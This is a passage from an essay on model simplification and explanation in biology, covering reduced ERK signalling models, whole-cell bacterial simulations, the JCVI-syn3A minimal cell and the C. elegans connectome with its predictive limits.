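The 12-parameter version fits all the data from the original experiments. It omits six parameters from the 18-parameter version, including three from a branch of the network that nobody had measured in those experiments and the rate at which NGF leaves its receptor. Reducing the model from six parameters to four removes a branch that only NGF activates, leaving a small loop in which ERK activates a protein that inhibits ERK. When Transtrum and Qiu removed any of these four parameters, the fit became measurably worse.

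They went on anyway, because a rougher model could still show what controls adaptation. With two parameters left, the equations are

dE/dt = θ₁ × (EGF) − P × E

dP/dt = θ₂ × E

where E is the activity of ERK and P is the strength of the feedback. P keeps growing as long as ERK is active, so the activity can settle only at zero. This is integral feedback again, as in the bacterium, with a target of zero. The model no longer traces the exact shape of ERK's response, but it keeps the rise and the return.

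One of the two parameters only sets the unit of time, so rescaling time removes it. This leaves a single number, τ = θ₁/√θ₂, which measures the speed of the initial response relative to the speed of the recovery. A larger τ gives a higher peak and a slower return. For the rat cells in the original model, τ is about 1.6.

An experimenter could estimate τ from a graph of ERK activity without knowing the chemistry, but a curve fitted to that graph would not predict how τ changes with the amount of a protein. Transtrum and Qiu derived τ from the full model, so they have a formula for it in terms of reaction rates and protein amounts. In the formula, θ₁ is inversely proportional to the square of the amount of PP2A, an enzyme that switches off proteins in the chain. Doubling PP2A should therefore divide τ by four, as long as the approximations still hold.

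That advice has not passed an intervention test, though, because Transtrum and Qiu compared the smallest models with simulated data from the full model and reported no experiments that changed PP2A or any other protein. Their evidence that the four-parameter model represents a cell is therefore only as strong as the evidence for the 48-parameter model.

A biologist can't tell the mechanism from the shape of the response either. Transtrum and Qiu also reduced a second small circuit, in which the input, not the output, switches on the protein that restrains the output. With four parameters, both circuits could reproduce the same adaptation curve within the allowed error. Cutting the link from the output to the restraining protein would stop adaptation in the first circuit but make no difference in the second, which has no such link. To know which circuit a cell contains, a biologist needs information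 about its wiring or an experiment that interferes with it.

### Experiments that bring the details back

White and colleagues, who include Transtrum, found a more serious difficulty. To overcome sloppiness, Apgar and colleagues had searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the EGFR system for a small set that would determine all 48 parameters. They found five, which combined various doses of EGF and NGF with changes in protein levels, and calculated that these would determine every parameter to within 10%. But they simulated the experiments with the same 48-parameter model, so they assumed it was correct.

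White and colleagues asked what would happen if the real cell were a little more complicated than the model. They built a stand-in for the cell by replacing each Michaelis–Menten formula in the model with the full reaction behind it, in which the enzyme and substrate first form a complex. This raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70. They chose parameter values that fitted data like those from the original experiments and kept the Michaelis–Menten formula's error to at most 10% in any single reaction. Then they simulated Apgar's five experiments with the larger model and fitted the smaller one to the results.

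The five experiments contained 7,000 data points, so a good model's squared errors, with each error measured in units of its error bar, should have added up to about 7,000. The totals for the best fits were usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000. The simulated measurements had errors of 10%, but the model's inaccuracy raised the effective error to about 40%, enough for the error bars around a typical prediction to cover almost the whole range from no activity to full activity. White and colleagues conclude that the model had completely lost its predictive power, even though its parameters were much better determined than before. They estimate that a model would need about 60 parameters to account for the new data.

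The omitted detail was the one that the boundary method removes in its simplest example, and omitting it had been harmless under the original conditions. Simplified copies of language models failed similarly on unfamiliar patterns of brackets. An important difference is that refitting was the only change to the EGFR model between the two sets of experiments.

This evidence comes from a simulated cell. White and colleagues also studied real data, which makes it less likely that they had simply found a weakness of the Michaelis–Menten formula. The data measured how many cells in the lining of the small intestine survive two doses of radiation. A large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the same doses in reverse. A six-parameter model of DNA repair reproduced this difference after they fitted it to 19 experiments. The model's own error was about 0.8 times the measurement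 error, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

To determine the parameters better, they compared 21,870 possible combinations of dose, dose rate and rest time, and chose nine new experiments. They also repeated seven. When the model was fitted to all 35 experiments, its own error was twice the measurement error, and it could no longer predict the effect of the order of the doses. White and colleagues suggest that DNA repair proceeds at more speeds than the model includes. One effective speed was enough when the rest times were short, but in the wider set of experiments the same parameters had to represent incompatible speeds, and they fitted none of them well.

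Neither case shows that reducing models is a mistake. Refitting the repair model to all the data spoiled it, and someone who needed only the effect of dose order could have kept the earlier fit. White and colleagues recommend using a family of models at different levels of detail. They also mention choosing experiments that constrain the prediction someone needs, even if many parameters remain unknown. A bad fit can also be useful, because the places where it fails may show what chemistry the model is missing.

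The reason is that the Fisher information matrix adds up contributions from a chosen list of predictions, so a new kind of measurement adds terms and may make a sloppy combination of parameters stiff. With the two exponentials, a single decay rate of 1 was good enough for measurements up to time 2. At time 20, the true model, with rates 0.9 and 1.1, predicts almost four times as much radiation as the simpler one. Both amounts are minute, but if an instrument could measure them, the model would need both rates.

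The length of a reduced model therefore means little unless we know which questions the model is meant to answer. Four parameters are enough to model ERK's response to EGF in the conditions that the full model covers. Explaining why NGF keeps ERK active requires at least the six-parameter version, because the four-parameter model doesn't include NGF.

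## Simulating a whole bacterium

Transtrum and Qiu shrank their models by giving up predictions that nobody needed, whereas whole-cell modellers try to keep them all. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) simulated the life of a single *Mycoplasma genitalium* cell up to the moment it divides, aiming to include every gene whose function was known. *M. genitalium*, a parasite of the human urinary and genital tracts, was a natural place to start because it has only 525 genes, against more than 4,000 in *E. coli*.

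### Twenty-eight models in a loop

No single kind of mathematics suits everything a cell does. Differential equations like those for chemotaxis need a rate for every reaction, and nobody has measured many of these rates. Karr and colleagues divided the cell's activity into 28 processes and modelled each with whatever method suited the available data. Their model of metabolism, for instance, calculates how fast reactions would run if the cell grew as quickly as its food and enzymes allow. In their model of RNA breakdown, molecules decay at random, at a set average rate.

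The 28 submodels affect one another only through 16 shared variables, which together describe the state of the cell. Some of these are long lists, such as the number of copies of every protein. Others record the cell's mass and shape or the conditions around it. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Look up the current state of the cell.
2. Divide up the molecules that several processes need, such as the energy carrier ATP.
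3. Run each submodel on its own for one second of the cell's life.
4. Combine the results into a new state.

The simulation stops when the cell has divided, which takes about nine simulated hours, or more than 30,000 one-second rounds. Real processes affect one another continuously, so treating them as independent within each second is an approximation. But this method makes it easy to model how a cell's proteins make the materials for more proteins, because each second starts from whatever the previous one produced.

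The model has more than 1,900 parameters, which Karr and colleagues gathered from over 900 publications. Many of the measurements came from other bacteria, because *M. genitalium* is hard to grow and study. Some contradicted each other. For example, the published figure for the amount of DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome. The model includes only 401 of the 525 genes, because the other 124 had no known function (Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues, 2020, *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models*).

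*Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023) reports that the program is nearly 3,000 pages of code. At 2,000 characters a page, that would be about six million characters, ten times the number of letters in the bacterium's DNA. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could work out the cell's growth rate from the DNA alone. A full record of every molecule in the cell at every second would also be far longer than the program. Still, as with the scripts that train neural networks, the way to get an answer from the program is to run it.

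### How often it was right

Karr and colleagues first simulated 128 normal cells and checked the results against the data they had used to build the model, such as the cell's doubling time and chemical composition. The results matched, as expected. The model also did fairly well on data they had not used to build it. Its concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of values measured in *E. coli* for every molecule in one data set and 70% of those in another. However, a factor of ten is a wide margin, and *E. coli* is a different species from the one they simulated.

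They then deleted each gene in turn, in more than 3,000 simulations, and compared the outcomes with a laboratory study that had disrupted genes one by one to find which ones the bacterium could live without. The model correctly predicted whether a gene was essential 79% of the time. A bacterium with so few genes needs most of them. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* (2021) counts 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would have been right 73% of the time, only six percentage points below the model.

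The model does distinguish between genes, however. Karr and colleagues put the probability of such agreement by chance at less than one in ten million. The model also shows why each simulated cell dies. Cells without certain metabolic genes can't make any of their main components, while cells without some other genes grow almost normally at first, sometimes for more than a generation, until a vital protein runs low. The outcome also depends partly on chance. When Rees-Garbutt and colleagues simulated the deletion of each of 359 genes ten times, 41 of the deletions produced a dividing cell in some runs and a failed one in others.

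Predicting how fast the surviving strains grow was harder. Karr and colleagues measured 12 strains with one disrupted gene each, and the model's growth rates were consistent with two-thirds of the measurements. Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues, in *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model* (2013), extended the comparison to all 86 viable strains whose growth they could measure. The simulated and measured rates were statistically indistinguishable for 84% of the strains, but they calculated that assuming every viable strain grows at the normal rate would give 94%.

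A single sentence was therefore more accurate on those measurements than 3,000 pages of code. Minimum description length would also favour the sentence, since it is shorter and needs fewer corrections. However, the sentence applies only to strains already known to be viable, and it does not explain why a particular strain grows slowly.

The model's energy budget did not balance either. According to a figure caption in Karr and colleagues' paper, the modelled processes use only 44.3% of the energy that growing cells have been observed to produce, but the main text gives 44% as the size of the gap, which would leave 56% accounted for. Karr and colleagues point out that other researchers had already noticed bacteria producing more energy than their growth seems to require, perhaps because some reactions waste it. The missing energy could therefore be a discovery about the cell or a sign that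 the model lacks some processes, and we can't determine which from the simulation.

### What the errors were good for

The model's best-known result involves a gene called *lpdA*. Simulated cells without it died, but an earlier laboratory study had listed the gene as non-essential, so Karr and colleagues initially counted the prediction as wrong. When they grew real cells without the gene, their usual test detected no growth. A second method showed that the cells did grow, but about 40% more slowly than normal.

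The protein made from *lpdA* is part of a group of enzymes called the pyruvate dehydrogenase complex, where it passes electrons to a carrier molecule, NAD. Since real cells survived without it, Karr and colleagues suspected that another enzyme could do the same job badly. They searched the genome for similar proteins, and the closest by far was an enzyme called Nox, whose gene sits beside two genes for other parts of the complex. They calculated that to produce the growth they had measured, Nox would need to carry out the reaction about 50 times a second, only about 5% of its top speed.

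This proposal is sensible, but the researchers didn't test it on the enzyme itself. They chose the figure of 50 to make the model match the strain's growth, so the match is not extra evidence. The evidence comes from the sequence and the position of the gene. The simulation showed that nothing already in the model could replace the missing protein, so the researchers knew what to look for.

Sanghvi and colleagues went further with three other enzymes. In each case, disrupting a gene slowed the real bacteria by a different amount from the simulated ones, even though the model included a backup enzyme that could partly make up for the loss. They suspected that the model had the wrong speed for the backup, since they had taken that value from another species. They calculated the speed that would make the simulated growth match the measured growth, then made the enzymes in *E. coli*, purified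 them and measured their speeds.

The original speeds were wrong by factors of 10 to 10,000, and the new measurements agreed well with the model's revised speeds. For thymidine kinase, the inferred and measured values were both 0.215 reactions a second. For glycerol kinase, the inferred value was 0.46 and the measured value was 0.80. The comparison for the third enzyme is weaker because the model gave only a lower limit. Sanghvi and colleagues had used a value of 0.5 and measured 78.1.

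I think this is the strongest evidence for the model. Researchers used it to go from the growth of whole cultures to correct predictions about single molecules that nobody had measured in this species. A simpler model of metabolism alone did not identify which enzymes to examine. However, in the glycerol kinase case, the growth prediction was better with the inferred enzyme speed than with the measured one. The inferred speed may have been compensating for another error, such as the model overestimating how much glycerol the cell has available. Sanghvi and colleagues also stress that they had only three cases.

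Using the model to design an organism would be a much harder intervention test. Rees-Garbutt and colleagues used two search algorithms to delete genes from the simulated bacterium in tens of thousands of combinations, keeping those that still produced a dividing cell. The smallest design had 236 genes, but only 18% of simulated cells with this design divided. Restoring one gene, which helps the pyruvate dehydrogenase complex work, raised this to 33%. The researchers did not build any of the designs. A real version of the smallest would need about 360 genes if, as they assumed, the bacterium needs all 124 genes that the model leaves out.

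### Does a long model explain anything?

Peter Freddolino and Saeed Tavazoie reviewed the model in 2012 and took prediction as the standard for judging it. Its predictive record is mixed. Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard, called it "neither simple nor elegant" but effective. He objected instead to what people expect from such models, because a model describes its makers' assumptions about a cell, and all its conclusions are already implicit in those assumptions. For example, the *M. genitalium* model omits lysine acetylation, a common chemical change to proteins, so researchers can't use the model to learn about it.

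*Models in biology* (Gunawardena, 2014) describes a model as a machine for deducing conclusions from assumptions. If the assumptions are fundamental laws of physics, we may be able to rely on the conclusions. Models of molecules in cells usually rest on guesswork and observed regularities, so running one tests its assumptions. On this view, the model's failure on *lpdA* was useful because it exposed the false assumption that the cell had no substitute for the missing protein.

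Gunawardena contrasted the whole-cell model with two very short models. Mendel used school algebra to infer that inheritance works through discrete units, long before anyone knew what a gene was. Michaelis and Menten's formula assumes a complex of enzyme and substrate, which Britton Chance detected about 30 years later. Both models ignored nearly everything about the organism or the reaction, but each implied that something new had to exist to explain the data.

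The contrast is a good one, but I think it understates what people can find by studying a large simulation. Karr and colleagues noticed that their simulated cells varied widely in how long they took to begin copying their DNA and how long the copying took, with standard deviations of 64% and 39% of the average. Yet the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. A cell that starts late has had more time to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster and catches up.

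That explanation takes one sentence, and a reader can follow it without running the program. It also suggests an experiment, since giving cells extra building blocks should shorten the copying stage. But it explains the simulation, and Gunawardena warned that the effect might not occur in real bacteria. The researchers had to find the explanation by examining simulated cells much as they would examine living ones. *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* (2021) states that, with so many parameters acting together, the model itself "has to be treated as a black box".

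### A living cell with unexplained genes

Another way to make a cell easier to understand is to remove as much of it as possible. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) synthesised the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a relative of *M. genitalium*, and transplanted it into a living cell. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* (2023) recounts how the researchers then cut the genome down from 1,079,000 letters to make a minimal cell, JCVI-syn3.0. A slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, has 543,000 letters and 493 genes, of which 452 code for proteins. It is easier to study because it divides more normally than JCVI-syn3.0.

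When Hutchison and colleagues announced JCVI-syn3.0 in 2016, they did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. They could still build it because they could test which genes the bacteria needed. They disrupted genes at random with pieces of DNA called transposons and saw which disruptions the bacteria survived. They kept genes in the design if cells died or grew poorly without them, even when they didn't know why. Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard that what he could not create, he did not understand. The minimal cell shows that people can create something without understanding all of it.

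The number of genes with unknown functions has fallen since. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (2019) classifies 91 of JCVI-syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023) mentions 30 essential genes of unknown function, and describes later work that assigned functions to all 452 by comparing sequences, predicting protein structures and examining protein interactions. These assignments may not bring the count to zero, because a function inferred from a resemblance is still a hypothesis until someone tests the protein, as with Nox.

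### The simulation of 2026

In 2022, Thornburg and others presented a simulation of JCVI-syn3A and described predicting the cell's behaviour correctly as a test of whether they understood the minimal requirements for life. In March 2026, the same group, led by Zaida Luthey-Schulten at the University of Illinois, published a three-dimensional simulation of the cell's entire cycle in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026). The simulation tracks where things are in the cell as well as how many there are.

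Like the 2012 model, it combines several kinds of mathematics. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* lists four. Ordinary differential equations describe metabolism, where molecules are plentiful enough to be described by averages. Copying genes into RNA involves small numbers of molecules, so the program treats it as a series of chance events. For processes such as making proteins, the program also tracks how molecules spread through the cell. The fourth method, Brownian dynamics, simulates the chromosome's movement by treating it as a long chain of beads jostled by its surroundings.

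Simulating the chromosome took so much computation that the team dedicated a graphics processor to it. With that setup, one 105-minute cell cycle took six days to simulate on a supercomputer, about 80 times as long as in the living cell. Across repeated runs, the average division time was within about two minutes of the real one, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium’s Full Life Cycle*.

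The agreement with the measured doubling time is a good check that the model's parts fit together, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast of something unknown would be, because researchers had measured the doubling time before the model was built. Images of real cells also influence the simulated division time, through the growth of the membrane. In a typical run reported in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), the cell finishes copying its DNA by 50 minutes and doubles its volume by 65, but doubles its surface area only at 105. Two small spheres have 26% more surface than one large sphere of the same total volume, so the cell can't finish dividing until it has made enough membrane, and the division time depends heavily on how fast the membrane grows. Thornburg and colleagues derive that growth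 from the insertion of lipids and proteins, but they also constrain it with the images.

Another check used DNA sequencing. In a growing population, many cells are partway through copying their chromosomes, so DNA near where copying starts is more plentiful than DNA near where it ends. The simulated timings imply a ratio of 1.28 between the two, and the measured ratio is about 1.2. The simulation's copying speed, 100 letters a second, came from experiments on related bacteria.

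The model leaves out polysomes, which are groups of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) working along the same strand of RNA. As a result, ScienceBlog reports, it makes slightly too little of some proteins, especially large ones.

### A force to separate the chromosomes

Before a bacterium divides, it has to separate its two copies of the chromosome. Many bacteria have dedicated protein systems for this, but JCVI-syn3A lacks the best-known ones. In the March simulation, the chromosomes did not separate properly by themselves, so the team added a force of about 12 trillionths of a newton to push them apart. Maytin and two colleagues, who had all worked on that simulation, call the force "fictitious" and biologically artificial.

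The added force matters little for predicting how long the cell takes to divide, but it matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if the cell had fewer of the proteins that organise its DNA, because the simulated chromosomes would presumably move apart anyway.

In a follow-up published in May 2026, Maytin and colleagues tried to do without the force. They concentrated on SMC complexes, which attach to DNA and reel it into loops. Looping gathers each copy of the chromosome into its own territory, while enzymes called topoisomerases let tangled strands pass through each other. The team found that one quantity predicts fairly well whether the copies will separate:

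loop coverage = N × v × τ / L

Here N is the number of active SMC complexes on each chromosome, v is how fast each reels in DNA, τ is how long each stays attached, and L is the length of the chromosome, 543,379 letters. Loop coverage is roughly the share of the chromosome in loops, and separation generally needs a coverage of about 1. The March simulation had 50 complexes, each reeling in 500 letters a second but staying attached for only four seconds, which gives a coverage of 0.18. At the same speed, 20 complexes that stay attached for 100 seconds give a coverage of 1.84, and the chromosomes separate with no added force.

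Coverage combines three uncertain numbers into one that mostly determines the outcome, much as τ did for the adaptation of ERK. But the rule is not exact. Among the 27 combinations tested, one with a coverage of 0.92 worked and another with 1.29 failed. Combinations with a coverage of 1.84 also failed when five complexes made very large loops or 50 made small ones.

Real cells may not meet the condition. Estimates from protein counts allow for roughly 12 to 50 active complexes, and in *E. coli* a similar complex stays attached for about 65 seconds, so the required number and attachment time are plausible. The required speed is less plausible, because in other bacteria SMC complexes often move about as fast as the machinery that copies DNA, which in JCVI-syn3A would mean 100 letters a second. At that speed the simulated chromosomes did not separate in time, even with 50 complexes that each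 stayed attached for 200 seconds.

Looping in the new simulation squeezed the DNA into a tighter mass than microscope images show, so Maytin and colleagues temporarily tripled the thickness of the simulated strands to spread them out. They argue that this makes up for movements too slow to simulate, but allow that it may be standing in for missing physics, such as electrical repulsion between strands. The chromosomes also separated without this step when loop coverage was high enough, so the thickening doesn't seem to be a second fictitious force. The simulated ribosomes still drifted to the edge of the cell, whereas in real cells they are spread almost evenly. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) proposes that positively charged proteins keep the ribosomes spread out in real cells.

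The simulation also disagrees with experiments about which parts of the chromosome touch. In experiments on cells that have stopped growing, distant parts touch about equally often, however far apart they are along the DNA. The simulation reproduced this only when SMC complexes stayed attached for 2,500 seconds, which Maytin and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also predict how contacts should change during the cell cycle, with the two new copies touching most often in the first few minutes after copying starts. Testing that will require a population of minimal cells that all begin copying their DNA at the same time.

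## The worm connectome: a complete wiring diagram without a complete explanation

Since 1986, biologists have known every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* and nearly all the connections between them. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, sorted the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells. They also counted about 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, which connect neurons to muscles.

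To make the diagram, the researchers set worms in resin, cut them into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed the slices under an electron microscope. They followed each nerve fibre from photograph to photograph, labelling about 8,000 prints with drafting pens. They recorded every synapse twice, once from each side, and rechecked any that appeared only once. They had tried using a computer, but with only 64 kilobytes of memory it was not powerful enough. The project took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

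The diagram combines parts of several worms, including a male that supplied a stretch of the body that had not been reconstructed in a hermaphrodite. The wiring varies little between worms, which limits the error from combining them. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* also reports that there was a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly.

The researchers who mapped the worm's wiring were interested in genes as much as behaviour. Sydney Brenner, who began the research programme in the 1960s, wanted to find the role of every gene involved in building and running a nervous system, according to *Introduction to C. elegans*. Geneticists had already bred many mutant worms that moved abnormally, and White and colleagues hoped a diagram of the normal wiring would help explain why.

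### The touch circuit

A worm backs away from a light touch near its head and moves forward when touched near its tail. In 1985, Martin Chalfie, John Sulston and the four researchers who made the wiring diagram explained this behaviour with a circuit of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. Receptors at the front connect to interneurons called AVD, which help drive backward movement, while those at the rear connect to interneurons called PVC, which help drive forward movement.

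Researchers tested the touch circuit by killing cells with a laser. Worms without the front receptors ignored a touch near the head but still responded to one near the tail, and worms without the rear receptors did the opposite. The experiments also showed that the worm gains a second route for touches at the front as it matures, through interneurons called AVB.

The account also holds for a stimulus it was not based on. Tapping the worm's dish shakes the whole animal and excites both sets of receptors, and an adult usually responds by backing up. If the two sets compete, a worm without front receptors should move forward, and a worm without rear receptors should back up farther than usual. Stephen Wicks and Catharine Rankin found both effects in 1995.

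The touch circuit therefore does well on all three tests. A few sentences describe it, it predicts the response to a tap, and killing particular cells has the expected effects. But the wiring diagram did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. When Wicks, Rankin and a colleague later built a numerical model of the response to taps, they had to infer this from the behaviour of worms with missing cells.

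Some questions can be answered from the pattern of connections alone. In 2017, researchers used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, to work out which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. They predicted that of the six motor neurons in the DD class, only DD04, DD05 and DD06 would affect movement if killed individually. Killing DD04 or DD05 disturbed movement in the rear of the body, while killing DD02 or DD03 did not. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the neurons' class alone.

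### What the diagram leaves out

To predict how much a neuron will respond, we need to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits and how strongly. Suppose neuron A influences neuron C through two intermediaries, each passing on a fifth of A's signal. With the same wiring diagram, the two effects add up to two-fifths of the signal if both routes excite C, but cancel out if one excites it and the other inhibits it.

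Researchers can guess the strength of a connection from its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits from the genes active in the two neurons, but these guesses can be wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY instead because it also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals.

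Neuropeptides can also drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that their images would miss such signals. Other researchers have since mapped where the signals might go. Peixoto's *C. elegans extrasynaptic monoamine and neuropeptide networks* catalogues one such map, in which a link runs from each neuron that releases a substance to each neuron with a receptor for it, however far apart they are. But a receptor shows only that a neuron could respond to a signal, not when the signal arrives or how much it matters.

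The worm's internal state also changes what its neurons do. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brains of behaving worms and found that some neurons represented different aspects of behaviour depending on the worm's state. Worms can also learn within a minute-long trial, as *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out, so a neuron's response may change during the experiment that measures it. A prediction based only on fixed wiring would be the same before and after the worm learned.

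### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a laser for up to half a second and recorded the others. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, covering 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

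Only 1,310 pairs of neurons, about 6%, met the researchers' strict standard for a reliable response. Many of the remaining pairs were undecided, because the researchers also required strong evidence to classify two neurons as *not* functionally connected. Even so, they classified a large fraction of the directly wired pairs that way.

A signal can travel between two neurons through other neurons, so counting the synapses that directly connect them is not a fair test of the diagram. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using the known wiring, common assumptions about how neurons behave, and estimates from gene activity of whether each connection excites or inhibits. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more strongly. Directly wired neurons were also more likely than others to be functionally connected.

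But the simulation predicted the size of the responses poorly. The researchers scored it with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average response every time. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Its predictions improved when the researchers fitted the signs and strengths of the existing connections to the measurements, but remained poor.

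This result is also relevant to the length test. The diagram is short, since listing the two ends of every connection would take roughly 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. But if a model's errors are larger than those from guessing the average, correcting them will usually take more bits too, so including the model makes a description of these measurements longer.

To find out how much signalling happens outside synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with impaired release of neuropeptides and some other substances used in such signalling. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. In 53 pairs, one neuron reliably responded to the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, which makes these pairs candidates for communication entirely outside synapses. One pair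 is the left and right AVD neurons of the touch circuit, which have little or no direct wiring between them.

The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases.

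The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilised and their genetic modifications made them unusually sluggish even when free. The simulation's assumptions about neurons could also account for some of its errors. Still, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than either synapse counts or the wiring simulation did. The atlas can therefore predict new observations, but it only catalogues what happens when someone stimulates each neuron and doesn't explain why it happens.

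### Fitting the wiring to the activity

The same laboratory later got much better results from the wiring. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, first posted in 2024, Matthew Creamer and colleagues let a model learn the strengths and signs of the connections from recordings. In its simplest form, such a model is

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + u(t) + noise

where x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t, u(t) is the stimulation, and A contains the strength of each neuron's effect on each other neuron. Creamer and colleagues forced an entry of A to be zero wherever the diagram shows no synapse. A neuron can still affect one it doesn't touch, because its signal can pass through a neighbour at one time step and reach the more distant neuron at the next.

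They tested the model on worms it had not been fitted to. The model's responses to stimulation correlated with the measured responses 92% as strongly as measured responses in two groups of worms correlated with each other. If the correlation between the two groups were 0.5, for example, a score of 92% would mean a correlation of 0.46 between the model and the data. The score is therefore not the percentage of variation explained, and it is not directly comparable with the R² from 2023.

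Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and allowing connections beyond those in the diagram did not improve the predictions. The pattern of wiring therefore contains information about how signals travel, even though the diagram alone gives poor predictions. However, *When Does the Real Wiring Win* (2026), which studies fly models, cautions that a common method of shuffling networks does not account for the shapes of neurons or the resources that long connections require. A real network might outperform one shuffled this way partly because its wiring reflects these physical constraints.

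Signals outside synapses may still matter, although the 92% score seems to leave little room for them. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports Creamer's view that they may be a small part of the total but very important for particular pairs of neurons. Differences between worms could also hide some of these signals. A fitted model could reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide signal through a chain of synapses, giving the right response through the wrong mechanism. The mutant experiments help detect this because they disrupt neuropeptide release without changing the wiring diagram.

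The fitted model comes closer to passing an intervention test than the diagram does, since it predicts the effects of stimulating a neuron. But researchers fitted it to stimulation experiments. Predicting how a freely moving worm behaves after losing a neuron would be a harder test, which the explanation of the touch circuit has already passed.

The model also explains little to a human reader. Hannes Buelow, a biologist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the model doesn't show people where the causal influence comes from. Buelow suggested studying one well-understood part of the network, such as the sensory system, to find out.

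Models of smaller parts of the nervous system are easier to inspect. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control forward and backward movement, driven by more than 100 neurons that connect to them. The model reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing. The paper also uses the model to study what gap junctions contribute, which would be harder with a model that only predicts activity.

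Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these networks could predict brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate.

*Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) looks for a short description of the whole network by assuming that the strongest route between neurons prevails, instead of adding up every route. Each of its five worm networks then reduces to a handful of dominant feedback loops. Some of these match known circuits, and others are new candidates for experiments. This is an appealing way to shorten the map, but recovering known circuits is a weaker test of the theory than finding that one of the new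 loops does what the theory implies.

The real wiring does not have an advantage at every task. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small component to read its output. Randomised networks often did better than the worm wiring on the chosen benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Creamer's result, because the benchmarks tested general computing ability, whereas Creamer's model had to predict the activity of real worms.

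### Simulating the worm and its body

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the entire animal. Its February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a working simulation of 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. The simulated neurons are identical apart from their connections. Signals travel from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't sense what it touches. The only behaviour simulated is crawling.

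OpenWorm's standard simulation run covers 15 milliseconds. The project reports that the simulated speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms, but acknowledges that its software for checking movement automatically is broken. A 15-millisecond run alone could not test the wave frequency, because a real worm takes far longer to complete one wave of its body.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does include feedback from the body and surroundings. Its neurons are more detailed than OpenWorm's, but it has only 136 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag, and that the correlations between its neurons differ from the recorded ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The modellers had adjusted the connections to reproduce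 recorded activity, so the error measures how well the model fits that activity, not how well it would predict something new.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulation works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and two colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body by training an artificial neural network to translate motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" because the trained network could compensate for the mismatch between the worm's brain and the fly's body.

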